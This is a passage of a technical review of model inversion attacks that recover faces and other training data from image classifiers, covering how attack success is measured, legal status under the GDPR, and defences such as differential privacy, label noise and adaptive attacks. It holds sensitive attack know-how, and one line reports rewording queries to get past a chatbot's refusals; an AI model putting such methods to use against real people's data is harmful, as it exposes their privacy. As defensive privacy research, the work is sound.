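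These errors suggest that PPA's true success rate was below 28%. If s is the true share of good likenesses, Gemini should say yes to 95% of those and to 23% of the rest:

$$0.952\,s + 0.229\,(1 - s) = 0.284$$

This gives s ≈ 0.08. With the lower error rate of 15%, s is about 0.17. Both estimates assume that Gemini's error rates on PPA's faces match its averages over the ten set-ups.

The human answers also suggest that some of the false positives may be partial likenesses. The four people split evenly on the 85 images that the researchers left out, more than a quarter of the total. Many recovered faces must therefore look somewhat like the intended person, which a yes-or-no question can't record.

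To test whether the attack itself causes the false positives, Ho and colleagues took real faces from FFHQ and gave each the name of a random person in FaceScrub. The second classifier matched only 0.9% of these faces to their assigned names, but it matched 90% of PPA's failed recoveries to their targets. With a second classifier of another design, the figures were 0.2% and 74%. So the optimisation must have put something into the failed recoveries that both the target model and the second classifier respond to.

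The failed recoveries may visibly resemble the person, for instance in the jaw or hairline, because the attack steered them towards her. A random stranger would resemble her only by chance. A closer control would be real photographs that the target model mistakes for her, such as the look-alikes that An and colleagues picked from CelebA for their baseline. If the second classifier accepted a far smaller share of those photographs than of the failed recoveries, partial likeness would be a much less plausible explanation.

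The choice of language model also matters in practice. ChatGPT-5 refused more than three quarters of the queries until the researchers removed the wording about identity. A newer Gemini model gave a result of 29% for PPA, compared with 28% for the first.

### When the second classifier is too strict

A second classifier can also reject good recoveries. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, scored the same recovered faces with two classifiers of the same design, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. In adversarial training, the classifier learns from pictures altered slightly to make it err. This pushes it to rely on features that small changes cannot disturb, which tend to be the ones people can see.

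In the clearest example, the target model was also adversarially trained. The ordinary classifier assigned 43% of the faces recovered from that model to the right person, while the adversarially trained classifier assigned 90%, probably because the attack recovered visible facial structure to which the ordinary classifier gave little weight.

Smith and colleagues do not treat either classifier as the truth. The 47-point gap shows how much the result depends on the choice of classifier. Their findings are compatible with those of Ho and colleagues, because an ordinary classifier can accept patterns that people cannot see and still miss a visible likeness. Which error dominates depends on the target model, so a single attack accuracy cannot be used as an upper or lower limit on the leak.

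### What this means for attacks through queries

All 26 original set-ups gave the attacker the target model's weights, so their false-positive rates do not carry over directly to attacks through queries, but the same problem probably occurs there. Li and colleagues, who designed SMILE, attribute the distorted faces that RLB-MI produced to its large number of queries. With 80,000 attempts to raise a score, some searches end in fooling images that the second classifier also accepts. Clipping the latent vector to typical values, as MIRROR and SMILE do, makes this less common.

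Their measurements support this explanation. Against an InceptionV1 classifier of 8,631 people, with the FFHQ generator, RLB-MI had an attack accuracy of 71% and MIRROR 55%. Yet RLB-MI's faces were on average about a third further, in feature distance, from the nearest real photographs of the intended people. RLB-MI had both the higher attack accuracy and the greater distance in all four tests on classifiers of these 8,631 people. The second classifier in these tests was trained on the same collection of faces as the first, and fooling images transfer most easily between models trained on the same data.

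The supplement by Ho and colleagues adds one attack that uses only labels, BREP-MI. Its attack accuracy against a CelebA classifier was 81%, and Gemini confirmed 73%. PLG-MI, which had the weights, reached an attack accuracy of 99%, but Gemini confirmed only 74%. The comparison is rough because the two tests may have used different public pictures, but it suggests that attack accuracy exaggerates the advantage of having the weights, perhaps because gradients make it easier to find images that fool the classifier.

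To test DiffMI, which attacks systems that compare embeddings, Wang and colleagues check whether a recovered face matches other photographs of the same person, not just the one whose embedding the attacker had. They average the results over four recognition systems, only one of which the attack optimised against. They include that system because a face it accepts is a security failure even if every other system rejects it. For measuring privacy loss, it makes more sense to leave the attacked system out, since a face that only one system recognises may reveal nothing about the person's appearance.

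### Asking people

*Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025), which attacks models that answer questions about pictures, reports attack accuracy measured with a second classifier, with a multimodal language model and with human participants. Human judgement is the closest available standard for likeness, but people's answers depend heavily on how researchers design the survey.

Participants who must choose one of five photographs will be right 20% of the time when the recovered face resembles nobody. Both GAMIN's volunteers and Deep-BMI's participants could decline to choose, and Deep-BMI's survey also included recovered faces of people who were not in the photographs. Answers about those faces give a baseline for the rest. If participants still pick one of the five photographs 30% of the time when the right person is absent, and their mistakes spread evenly, they pick each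 photograph by accident 6% of the time. A recognition rate of 40% when the person is present would then be strong evidence of a likeness, while 10% would not.

The wrong options should look like the right one, whereas Deep-BMI's survey used random people. A face recogniser not used in the attack could pick strangers who look like the intended person.

As controls, real photographs of the person set the top of the scale, and faces recovered from a model that was not trained on that person's photographs set the bottom.

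A survey also needs enough recovered faces, and the GAMIN and Deep-BMI surveys both had too few. Estimating the true rate to within about 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 100 randomly chosen faces, and getting within 5 points takes nearly 400. Several people should judge each face, since opinions often differ, and researchers should report the faces on which the judges disagreed.

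In the tests of MIRROR and LOKT, participants chose which of two recovered faces looked more like the person. This is an easier task, and it shows which attack does better, but both faces may be poor likenesses.

### Which training pictures did the attack recover?

An attack that recovers the same photograph over and over can still have perfect attack accuracy. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (Li, Bai and colleagues, AAAI 2025) gives the example of a private collection of five pictures. One attack reproduces all five and another reproduces one of them five times, but both have an attack accuracy of 100%.

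FID is sensitive to the missing variety, but also to duplicates that make no difference to privacy. In another of their examples, two attacks recover the same four pictures, but the one that also returns extra copies gets a worse FID (27.5 versus 18.3).

Their own measure starts from the private pictures:

1. For each recovered image, find the private picture closest to it and record the distance.
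2. For each of the N private pictures, take the smallest distance recorded for it, d.
3. Give the picture a score of 1/(d + c), where the constant c keeps the score from growing without limit. A private picture that was not the closest to any recovered image scores 0.
4. Average the scores over all N pictures.

With c = 1, the attack that reproduces all five pictures scores 1, and the attack that reproduces a single picture scores 1/5. Duplicates don't change either score. A variant uses the average recorded distance instead of the smallest.

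Li, Bai and colleagues applied this to white-box attacks on a classifier trained to recognize 1,000 people from about 51,000 photographs. Most of the photographs were not the closest match for any recovered image. Changing how the generator learned raised PPA's new score from 0.52 to 0.71 but left its attack accuracy at 97.7%, so attack accuracy did not reflect a large gain in variety.

The score also has a weakness, because every recovered image has a closest private picture, however little the two look alike. Another attack scored 0.43 even though its attack accuracy was only 50%. Wen and colleagues use a similar measure, coverage, which is the share of private pictures that are the closest match for at least one recovered image. Against the classifier trained on 20,000 photographs, the 2015 search covered 55% of them by structural similarity and PLG-MI covered 19%, although the 2015 search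 returned poor images. Coverage is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how close the matches are, and researchers still have to decide what counts as close enough.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether better collections of recovered images contain better copies of individual photographs. They trained six classifiers on between 1,000 and 20,000 photographs and attacked each with PLG-MI. For each of 1,000 private photographs, they showed GPT-4o one recovered image from each classifier and asked which looked most like the photograph. It chose the image from the classifier with the smallest training set 28% of the time and the one with the largest 8% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. FID, however, improved from 128 to 85 as the training set grew. With more photographs of each person, the recovered faces were more realistic but less like any particular photograph.

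To make comparisons fairer, one proposed definition of data reconstruction requires the attacker to return as many images as the private collection contains. The attacker may generate more and discard some, but may not use the private pictures to decide which to keep. Without the limit on numbers, an attacker could "recover" everything by returning every possible image. The ban on using private pictures matters even for a handful of faces. If researchers generate fifty faces of a person and publish the one closest to that person's photograph, the result is better than an outsider could expect to obtain, because an outsider doesn't know which of the fifty to keep.

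Planting a mark in the training data tests more directly where a detail came from. Wen and colleagues put a black square in the corner of some training photographs and attacked the resulting classifier. DeepInversion and the attack from *The Secret Revealer* reproduced the square, but the inverse network of Yang and colleagues did not, even when the attacker's own pictures included it. If the attacker's public pictures do not contain the mark, reproducing it is good evidence that it came from the classifier.

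## What does a recovered image reveal about the people in the training data?

Class inversion returns an image that represents a class, so what it reveals about any one person depends on who else is in that class. If a class contains photos of only one person, a recovered face that resembles them reveals what they look like, whereas a recovered handwritten 3 doesn't identify anyone in particular, even though the classifier learned the digit from real people's handwriting. Since 2016, some privacy researchers have argued that much of what inversion returns is not a privacy leak, because any accurate model would have to contain it.

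### Who shares the class

Li, Bai and colleagues distinguish label-level privacy, which concerns what the pictures with one label have in common, from sample-level privacy, which concerns a single picture. In a face recogniser, all the pictures in a class show one person, so even a label-level leak reveals information about that person. Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) report in *Algorithms that remember* that, in the 2015 face experiments, skilled crowdworkers used a recovered face to pick the right person from a line-up 95% of the time. A varied set of recovered images can reveal more than general appearance, such as the preferred hairstyles, accessories and expressions that Li, Bai and colleagues mention.

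When many similar people share a class, a good recovery shows the type rather than any one person, as with the melanoma class discussed earlier. The same is true of digits. Tramèr and colleagues supported their extraction attack by showing that the recovered digits resembled stored training examples. Shokri and colleagues replied that all the handwritten 1s in MNIST look much alike, so any extracted 1 will resemble every 1 in the collection, including those not used for training.

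Shokri and colleagues also ran the 2015 inversion method on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes each contain varied images. None of the ten recovered images showed a recognisable object. The best, for trucks, vaguely resembled an average of all the trucks. The researchers expected the method to produce averages from other models with mixed classes too, such as an average of different patients' genomes from the warfarin model or of different people's journeys from a model that sorts people by their movements.

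Part of this result is out of date. The 2015 method had almost no image prior, and attackers with a good generator now recover pictures that often pass for the right breed of dog. But a convincing picture of a truck, like a blurred one, still doesn't show a particular truck. Shokri and colleagues also wrote that face recognition is the only case where each class is one person, but the palm and iris classifiers that Liu and Zhu attacked also have one person per class.

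### The case that inversion is only inference

The Dalenius desideratum is an old ideal in statistics that nobody should learn more about a person by using a model than they would have known without it. Shokri and colleagues point out that no useful model can meet this standard. A model that generalises has learned patterns that hold for the whole population, and anyone can apply those patterns to people whose data the developer never had.

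Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, illustrate this with smoking. Because medical researchers found that smoking causes cancer, anyone who learns that Mr S., aged 40, smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk of cancer. The researchers did not violate his privacy, since they may have made the discovery before he was born. To think otherwise, Bun and colleagues write, is "to define science to be a privacy attack". They were defending the US Census Bureau's privacy methods, but the argument also applies to image classifiers.

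Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, had already applied it to machine learning in a blog post of 14 June 2016, *Statistical inference considered harmful*. Honaker, Vadhan and Zhang (2022) list the post in *CS208 Spring 2022 Annotated Bibliography* as a response to inference attacks on machine learning. Shokri and colleagues rely on the post when they discuss the warfarin study. They argue that the link between gene and dose is a scientific fact about all patients, so a developer cannot hide it by choosing different patients or training the model differently.

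The warfarin results mostly support them. Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, propose measuring an attack against the best inferences one can make about people who are not in the data. A data set cannot leak the privacy of someone who is not in it, so success on outsiders is the baseline, and only the excess counts:

$$\text{leak} = \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{in the training data}] - \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{not in it}]$$

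For the gene it predicted best, the warfarin attack beat guessing from base rates by 22 points among the training patients and by about 19 among other patients. By this measure, only about 3 points come from leaked training data, and the other 19 reflect pharmacology that also applies to patients outside it. Francis and Wagner call the 3 points negligible and conclude that the attack is not a vulnerability.

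That last step is open to question. The gap was consistent when the researchers repeatedly re-split the patients into training and non-training groups, so it is real. But an average of 3 points could come from a tiny effect on everyone or a large effect on a few unusual patients, and these would have very different consequences for the people concerned.

For the US census, a proper baseline removed most of the apparent leak and left a smaller one that was easier to believe. The Census Bureau attacked its own 2010 statistics by reconstructing individual records and linking them to named people. With perfect linking data, it inferred race and ethnicity for 64% of people, and 75% of its inferences were right. Francis found that assigning everyone the majority race and ethnicity of their census block was also right 75% of the time, and covered 98% of people. After this criticism, the Bureau designed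 a new attack that was right 95% of the time for a group of about 3.3 million people who were unique in their block by sex and age band. Francis and Wagner accept this as a meaningful vulnerability, although it affects only about 1% of the population.

### Why a face is different

The smoking argument works because researchers would have found the link, and drawn the same conclusion about Mr S, without his record in the study. But if a developer removes all of Anna's photographs from a face classifier's training data, the classifier no longer has a class for her, so the attacker has nothing to invert. Any accurate model of Anna's face must contain her appearance, and a model can be accurate about her face only if it was trained on her photographs.

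When several patients share a class, each patient's influence on the recovered image shrinks as the class grows. So the number of people in a class matters more to the dispute over what the image reveals about them than whether the image looks realistic.

A recovered portrait adds little if the class label is Anna's full name and her photographs are on social media. It matters more when the label is a code, such as an employee number, because the face can reveal whose number it is. It also matters when Anna has kept her picture off the internet, or when the attacker wants to impersonate her at a door controlled by face recognition. The harm depends on what the attacker could have found out more easily by other means, which attack accuracy doesn't measure.

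Incidental details in recovered images also count against the claim that inversion returns only the information a model needs to be accurate. A model can recognise a Labrador without information about grass, or a parliamentarian's skin colour without information about suits, yet Chaplygin and Chacksfield recovered Labradors with grass, and GAMIN's portraits included the contours of clothing. The black square that Wen and colleagues planted in some training photographs also reappeared in the output of two attacks. Such details would be missing or different in another set of photographs, so they are evidence about the training data, though they usually show how someone collected the pictures rather than reveal anything about a particular person in them.

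The remaining reply is that inference can harm people even when it is not a leak. Veale and colleagues describe a view called group privacy, which holds that groups have a collective right to a say in how others characterise them. Their example is someone with a rare condition who gives data to a modeller and unintentionally makes the condition detectable in others. Similarly, one person's genome can reveal facts about their whole family. Refusing to join the study also does not protect a warfarin patient from having a gene inferred from their dose.

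Bun and colleagues would presumably call this science rather than a privacy violation. Both sides agree on what the attacker learns, but whether it counts as a privacy violation affects the remedy. If the harm comes from a person's own record, the developer can remove the record or limit its influence. If it comes from a general pattern, removing one person's data won't prevent it, and protection has to come from rules about who may make such inferences and what they may do with them.

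### Comparing people inside and outside the training data

The comparison Francis and Wagner propose is harder to make for faces than for genes, because the classifier has no class to attack for a person outside the training data. Researchers can instead use the control described earlier, a second classifier trained without Anna's photographs.

A second comparison tests whether the attack recovered only Anna's general appearance or also details of the photographs used in training. Suppose a researcher has twenty photographs of her, trains the classifier on ten and uses the attack to recover a face. If the face is as close to the ten unused photographs as to the ten used ones, the attack recovered her general appearance. If it is much closer to the used ones, the classifier has also leaked something about those particular pictures, perhaps a haircut she had only once.

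Some research on memorisation uses the same idea for single pictures. For a photograph x with label y, a standard definition is

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \Pr[T(x) = y \mid x \text{ in training}] - \Pr[T(x) = y \mid x \text{ left out}]$$

where the probabilities are over many training runs of the classifier T. An ordinary portrait of Anna might get the right label 95% of the time with the picture in the training data and 93% without it, so the classifier has hardly memorised it. For a picture of her in a carnival mask, the figures might be 95% and 10%. Wen and colleagues use this definition to study which classifiers leak more. Their finding that recovered faces looked more like particular photographs when the training set was small is consistent with it, since a classifier with few pictures depends more on each one.

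The warfarin study compared people inside and outside the training data, but for genes rather than faces. None of the face attacks described here seems to have been tested on matched sets of photographs used and not used in training. Li, Bai and colleagues came close by measuring which private photographs the recovered images resembled, and they found that those without a match tended to be more complex. But every photograph they compared was in the training data, so a match could reflect a general likeness just as easily as a copy.

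An attacker also cannot use class inversion to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership inference is designed to do this. In the original tests, on models trained on 10,000 shopping records, its median accuracy was 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's. On hospital records, it was above 70%.

Francis and Wagner warn that the share of a membership attack's guesses that are correct depends on how many of the people tested were in the training data. They imagine an attack that flags every member of the training data and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If half of 2,000 people are members, it flags 1,000 members and 50 others, so 95% of the people it flags are members. If only 1% are members, it flags 20 members and 99 others, so only 17% are. A stranger who wants to know whether a given person is in a hospital's data is usually closer to the second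 situation.

### When is a model personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It clearly covers the training photographs and the pictures of people that users send to the classifier. Whether it also covers the trained model is less clear. Veale and colleagues argued in 2018 that it can, if the model is vulnerable to inversion.

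They compare such a model to pseudonymised data, which are records with the names removed that can still be matched to people using additional information. European law treats these records as personal data. Here, the model is the pseudonymised training set and the attacker's other information is the key. For a face classifier with coded labels, the key could be a collection of named photographs on social media.

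The party holding the model need not also hold the key. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about IP addresses, the EU's Court of Justice held that data can be personal even if the additional information needed to identify someone belongs to another party. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, whether someone is identifiable depends on the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them, considering cost, time and available technology.

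Veale and colleagues define model inversion as an attack that is more accurate for people in the training data than for others. Their legal argument therefore already accounts for the objection that inference is not a leak. The argument applies most naturally to a classifier with one person per class, and only weakly to a model like the warfarin model, where the difference in accuracy was 3 points.

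If a model counts as personal data, its developer takes on several duties, and a company that received the model might have to publish where it came from. People could ask the developer to erase them from the model, which would usually mean retraining it. Sharing an invertible model without a legal basis could count as a data breach. Since every query uses the whole model, one person's objection might in theory block its use for everyone. Veale and colleagues themselves call treating models as personal data "far from advisable as a foundation for future algorithmic governance". Doing so would make people's rights depend on a security flaw that they would struggle to prove, and many harmful models have no such flaw.

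EU regulators have since adopted a similar test. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Authorities are to judge this case by case, considering all the means reasonably likely to be used, and the Board lists model inversion among the attacks that a developer can test against.

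The costs of the attacks described earlier are therefore legally relevant. SMILE, which uses scores, cost about $2.40 per face that a second classifier accepted, while LOKT, which uses only labels, would cost over $12,000 per face. An authority could reasonably call the likelihood significant in the first case and hesitate to do so in the second. It would also have to consider how many of the accepted faces look like the person.

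In September 2025 the Court of Justice qualified the broad reading of *Breyer*. In *EDPS v SRB*, an EU agency had sent pseudonymised comments to a consultancy. The court held that such data may be anonymous for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the people, while remaining personal data for the sender. The case did not concern a machine-learning model, but by analogy a face classifier could be personal data for the company that trained it and not for a customer who has no means of inverting it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR's definition of personal data. No EU court appears to have decided whether an invertible image classifier is personal data.

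### Has anyone done this outside a laboratory?

There seems to be no public record of anyone inverting a deployed image classifier to expose people in its training data. The closest examples are demonstrations on commercial services. An and colleagues recovered faces through Microsoft Azure and Clarifai, but the researchers had uploaded the photographs of the eight people involved. Shokri and colleagues likewise attacked models on Google's and Amazon's platforms that they had trained on data they chose. These tests show that the attacks work through a real service's interface, but nobody outside the experiments lost any privacy.

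The lack of cases is only weak evidence that the risk is small. A victim would have no way of knowing, and a provider that doesn't look for unusual patterns of queries might see only a customer sending many pictures of faces. But attackers also have easier options. Someone who knows a person's name can often find a photograph online, while a face recovered by inversion may be wrong in ways the attacker cannot check.

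## Which defences make recovery by queries harder?

Differential privacy, the best-known protection for training data, does little against class inversion. Changing what the service returns or how the classifier learns has worked better in tests, but few researchers have tried these defences against an attacker who adapts to them.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing any one record from the data can change the probability of a computation's result. The parameter ε sets this limit, so no result can become more than e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. Developers usually apply differential privacy to neural networks through DP-SGD, a training method that caps how far each example can move the weights and adds random noise to every step.

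Aïvodji and colleagues retrained their small perceptron with differential privacy (ε = 2.9, δ = 0.00001), which lowered its accuracy on new digits from 91% to 89%, and attacked all ten digits again. The surrogate's average fidelity was 0.74, compared with 0.73 without the protection, and it assigned 96% of the generated images to the intended digit, down from 100%. The average M-global score doubled from 0.08 to 0.16, but that score had been a poor guide to what people could recognise. They also repeated their survey and concluded that the protection had not stopped the attack.

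The guarantee covers one record, while class inversion recovers what all the records in a class have in common. Removing one handwritten 3 from about 6,000 hardly changes what a typical 3 looks like, so a training method can hide every single 3 and still learn the shape. Hiding the shape would take group privacy, a guarantee that covers the whole class at once. For a group of k records, ε grows k times:

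$$\varepsilon_k = k\,\varepsilon = 6{,}000 \times 2.9 = 17{,}400$$

At ε = 2.9, one record can make a result at most about 18 times as likely. At ε = 17,400, the limit has more than 7,500 digits, which is too large to give any protection. The allowance also grows, to kδe^((k−1)ε) for k records. It passes 1 at only five records, and an allowance of 1 makes the guarantee meaningless. By this formula, a face recogniser trained on seven photographs of each person would protect each photograph but not the person. A developer can treat all of one person's photographs as a single record, but this requires much more noise and reduces accuracy.

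*The Secret Revealer* reached the same conclusion for its white-box attack, against which differential privacy in its usual form was of little help.

A newer test looks better for DP-SGD. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the label-only attack BREP-MI on a classifier of 1,000 people from CelebA. Training with DP-SGD cut the attack accuracy from 73% to 44%, while the classifier still recognised 97.3% of the test photographs. The ε in that run was 115 million, far too large for the formal guarantee to be meaningful. The noise may have hindered the attack anyway, or the drop may come from other changes, such as the different kind of normalisation layer that DP-SGD required. With more noise, the attack accuracy fell to 17%, but the classifier's own accuracy fell to 61.7%.

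### Returning less information

In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart suggested rounding the confidence scores. If slightly changing one pixel raises a score from 0.3012 to 0.3014, rounding to two decimals hides the difference. The attacker can respond by making larger changes to the image. Attacks that search a generator's latent space already do this, because each step alters the whole face.

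Rounding does more damage to an attacker who trains a surrogate. Rounding to two decimals turns every score below 0.005 into zero, and since the scores add up to 1, at most 200 can stay above zero. In a classifier that recognises 8,631 people, nearly all the scores would become zero, including the low scores that SMILE's surrogate needs. Aïvodji and colleagues expected rounding to make GAMIN's surrogate a worse copy too. They also thought it might make the generator easier to train by blurring the boundaries that the surrogate learns, but they did not test rounding.

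Returning only the label removes every score. Label-only attacks showed that recovery then takes more work but is still possible, and for faces this defence barely lowered the number of people recovered.

A service can also return wrong labels on purpose. In randomised response, it gives the true label with probability p and otherwise a random other label. Jin and colleagues found that this lowered BREP-MI's attack accuracy only from 73% to 71% at p = 0.95, while the classifier's accuracy fell to 95.4%. The attack tolerates a few wrong labels because it averages over 32 points at a time. It enlarges its sphere only when all 32 labels agree. With 5% of labels wrong, this still happens about one time in five when all 32 points are in the target class.

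Query limits slow some attacks far more than others. At 1,000 queries a day, SMILE would need four days to recover one face, BREP-MI about two months and RLB-MI 80 days, while LOKT would need almost 35 years to train its generator. But the limit also restricts honest customers, and an attacker can get more queries by opening several accounts.

Li and colleagues expect providers to notice repetitive queries, but they did not test a detector. A real detector would have to distinguish an attacker searching for one person's face from a door camera that photographs the same employee every morning. The attacker can also skip SMILE's final refinement, which produces the near-identical queries, and keep the face recovered from the surrogate, though that face is usually a poorer likeness.

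### Making the answers stable

The largest reduction from a change to the output comes from Jin and colleagues' own method, Robust Privacy. For each query, the service makes N copies of the submitted image, adds random noise to every pixel, classifies all the copies and returns the most common label. Small changes to the image then rarely change the answer. Suppose a noisy copy gets the leading label with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. The answer then provably stays the same for every image within the distance

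$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Bigr)$$

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. Someone who sees only the label cannot tell the submitted image from any other image within that distance.

The table shows the results for BREP-MI against 100 of the 1,000 people, with 100 noisy copies per query.

| Noise strength σ | Classifier's accuracy | Attack accuracy |
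|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 73% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |

At σ = 0.10, the attack accuracy fell to 4%. At σ = 0.08, increasing the number of copies from 10 to 100 raised the classifier's accuracy from 78.3% to 81.6% and lowered the attack accuracy from 12% to 8%, but each answer then takes 100 classifications.

The true loss of accuracy may be larger. Jin and colleagues measured it on one photograph of each person, and the unprotected classifier got all 1,000 right, which is unusual for photographs that a face classifier was not trained on.

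Their explanation of the protection is also doubtful. They argue that BREP-MI's test points fall within the stable distance and so all return the same label. With σ = 0.05, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, that distance is 0.08. A 64-by-64 colour image has 12,288 values, so if pixels run from 0 to 1, this allows an average change per value of about a fifth of one brightness level. BREP-MI's test points are separate generated faces, which differ by far more. The provable guarantee can hardly cover them, so something else about the noise must be hindering the search. Perhaps the vote is insensitive to the fine details that distinguish one person from another.

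An attacker could avoid local probing by copying the classifier. Jin and colleagues tested their method against this kind of copying, called model extraction, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Adding more noise made the copy less accurate, but it also made the protected classifier less accurate, and they conclude that the method does not prevent copying. LOKT copies a face classifier from its labels and then inverts the copy, so it may threaten this defence more than BREP-MI does.

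### Changing what the classifier learns

A provider can also change the training, which protects the model even if somebody obtains its weights. Li and colleagues tested four such defences:

- MID, short for mutual information defence, penalises the classifier for passing on information about the picture that it doesn't need for the label. It also adds random noise when the classifier answers.
- BiDO penalises statistical dependence between the pictures and the network's internal representations, and rewards dependence between those representations and the labels.
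- Negative label smoothing changes the scores that the network learns to produce. Ordinary training aims for 1 for the right person and 0 for everyone else. This method aims slightly above 1 and slightly below 0, which pushes the network towards extreme certainty.
- Transfer learning starts with a network trained on public pictures, freezes its early layers and trains only the later ones on the private pictures.

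Each defence was applied to two networks that recognise 8,631 people, MobileNetV2 and the Swin Transformer. The attacks targeted 49 people and used the CelebA generator. PPA is a white-box attack, while RLB-MI and SMILE use only the network's scores.

| Defence | Network | Accuracy lost | PPA | RLB-MI | SMILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MID | MobileNetV2 | 3.2 points | 94% | 6% | 14% |
| MID | Swin | 3.7 | 84% | 18% | 6% |
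| BiDO | MobileNetV2 | 2.3 | 94% | 8% | 22% |
| BiDO | Swin | 1.6 | 55% | 8% | 22% |
| Negative label smoothing | MobileNetV2 | 2.1 | 88% | 4% | 31% |
| Negative label smoothing | Swin | 0.7 | 65% | 8% | 24% |
| Transfer learning | MobileNetV2 | 0.7 | 82% | 14% | 20% |
| Transfer learning | Swin | 1.2 | 35% | 4% | 10% |

The query attacks recovered 2 to 15 of the 49 faces in these tests, whereas PPA recovered 17 to 46. Li and colleagues conclude that the defences hurt black-box attacks much more than white-box ones, but the size of the effect is uncertain because they give no results for undefended versions of these two networks. SMILE recovered 42% and 44% of faces from undefended classifiers of the same people with other designs, so the defences seem to have cut its success by at least a quarter and often by half or more.

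MID's noise disrupted SMILE's refinement so badly that Li and colleagues left that step out and used the faces recovered from the surrogate. With the FFHQ generator, RLB-MI recovered 41% of faces from the MobileNetV2 network protected by MID and 27% from the Swin network, compared with 29% and 6% for SMILE. This is probably because RLB-MI's agent learns from 80,000 queries, which averages out much of the noise. An attacker using SMILE could also reduce the noise by sending each image several times and averaging the scores, provided the service draws fresh noise each time. Four queries per image would halve the noise.

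### Do these defences remove information?

MID, BiDO and transfer learning are all based on the idea that a classifier leaks less if it retains less information about its training pictures. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (July 2026), Torp, Smith and Breuer challenged this idea with white-box experiments on face classifiers.

BiDO is supposed to reduce the dependence between pictures and a network's internal representations, but at four points in a 152-layer network, this dependence was slightly higher with BiDO than with no defence. Changing BiDO's settings did lower the dependence, from 73.7 to 2.2 at the first point, but the attack then recovered 82% of faces instead of 78%.

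They also deleted about 98% of the pixels from every training picture before training. The resulting classifier was 91% accurate, and PPA still recovered 59% of its faces, compared with 63% for an undefended classifier of similar accuracy trained on complete pictures. Hiding most of each picture therefore gave little protection, but PPA did not necessarily recover the deleted pixels from the classifier. The remaining pixels must identify people well, since they were enough for 91% accuracy, and the attacker's public generator can fill in the rest of a plausible face.

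In a third experiment, the networks learned randomly assigned labels. They memorised more than 99% of the training pictures, yet the attack recovered nothing close to them. But a random class contains pictures of many different people, so class inversion has no common face to find. The result is therefore weak evidence about attacks that try to extract individual pictures.

Torp and colleagues propose that the protection comes from non-robust features, patterns too faint for people to see that still help a classifier tell classes apart. A classifier that relies on them can be accurate without encoding much that a person would recognise, but tiny changes to a picture fool it easily. They altered each pixel value by at most 0.0005, an eighth of one brightness level, and compared the accuracy that remained with the share of faces PPA recovered:

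| Classifier of 530 people | Accuracy after tiny changes | Faces recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90% | 88% |
| BiDO | 85% | 78% |
| MID | 77% | 39% |
| Transfer learning | 0% | 19% |

Across 18 classifiers, a formula based on accuracy with and without such changes predicted the attack accuracy to within about 4 points on average. With four predictors and only 18 classifiers, some of that fit is bound to be due to chance.

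Training classifiers to depend on non-robust features tests whether those features cause the protection. The method takes a picture of Anna, adds a faint pattern that makes the current network classify it as Ben, and trains the network to label the altered picture "Ben". In ten training runs, half with this extra step, it cut attack accuracy from 84% to 6.5%. This is much stronger evidence than the correlation. The drawback is that a face-recognition lock trained this way would be harder to invert but easier to fool.

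### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Three months later, the same Dartmouth group showed that part of the measured protection came from testing against a fixed attack. Smith and colleagues kept PPA's generator and the target models but raised the attack's learning rate tenfold and replaced its loss. One of the replacements borrows the idea behind negative label smoothing by setting the target score at about 1.05 instead of 1, so the search, like PLG-MI's, keeps moving even when the target model's confidence is at its maximum.

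The table compares the standard attack with the most successful version for each 152-layer classifier.

| Defence | FaceScrub, standard | FaceScrub, adapted | CelebA, standard | CelebA, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 97% | 46% | 70% |
| BiDO | 75% | 88% | 36% | 52% |
| MID | 39% | 59% | 47% | 78% |
| Transfer learning | 15% | 46% | 28% | 51% |
| Negative label smoothing | 11% | 69% | 34% | 36% |
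| Training on non-robust features | 6% | 6% | 5% | 6% |

On FaceScrub, negative label smoothing looked like the best practical defence until a changed attack recovered 69% of the faces. It remained effective on CelebA, where MID did worse than no defence. Transfer learning kept a clear advantage on both datasets, although its classifiers were three to five percentage points less accurate than the undefended ones. All these percentages come from an ordinary second classifier, so they have the same weaknesses as attack accuracy.

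The two Dartmouth papers differ on how widely the link with robustness applies. Torp and colleagues excluded defences such as negative label smoothing, which they thought worked by suppressing the attacker's gradients. Smith and colleagues argue that these defences were exceptions only because the standard attack failed on them. When they used adapted attacks and an adversarially trained second classifier, the old formula's typical error on defences and training methods it had not been fitted to fell from 28 points to 16. The link therefore applies more widely than Torp and colleagues claimed, but an error of 16 points is too large for judging an individual classifier.

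Robust Privacy uses voting to make a classifier more stable under small changes. By the Dartmouth account, a more stable classifier should leak more, yet BREP-MI recovered far fewer faces from this one. Both results can be right if the noise in the voting hides the faces from BREP-MI's label-only search without removing them from the classifier. Running PPA through the voting classifier, or training LOKT's surrogates on its labels, would test this.

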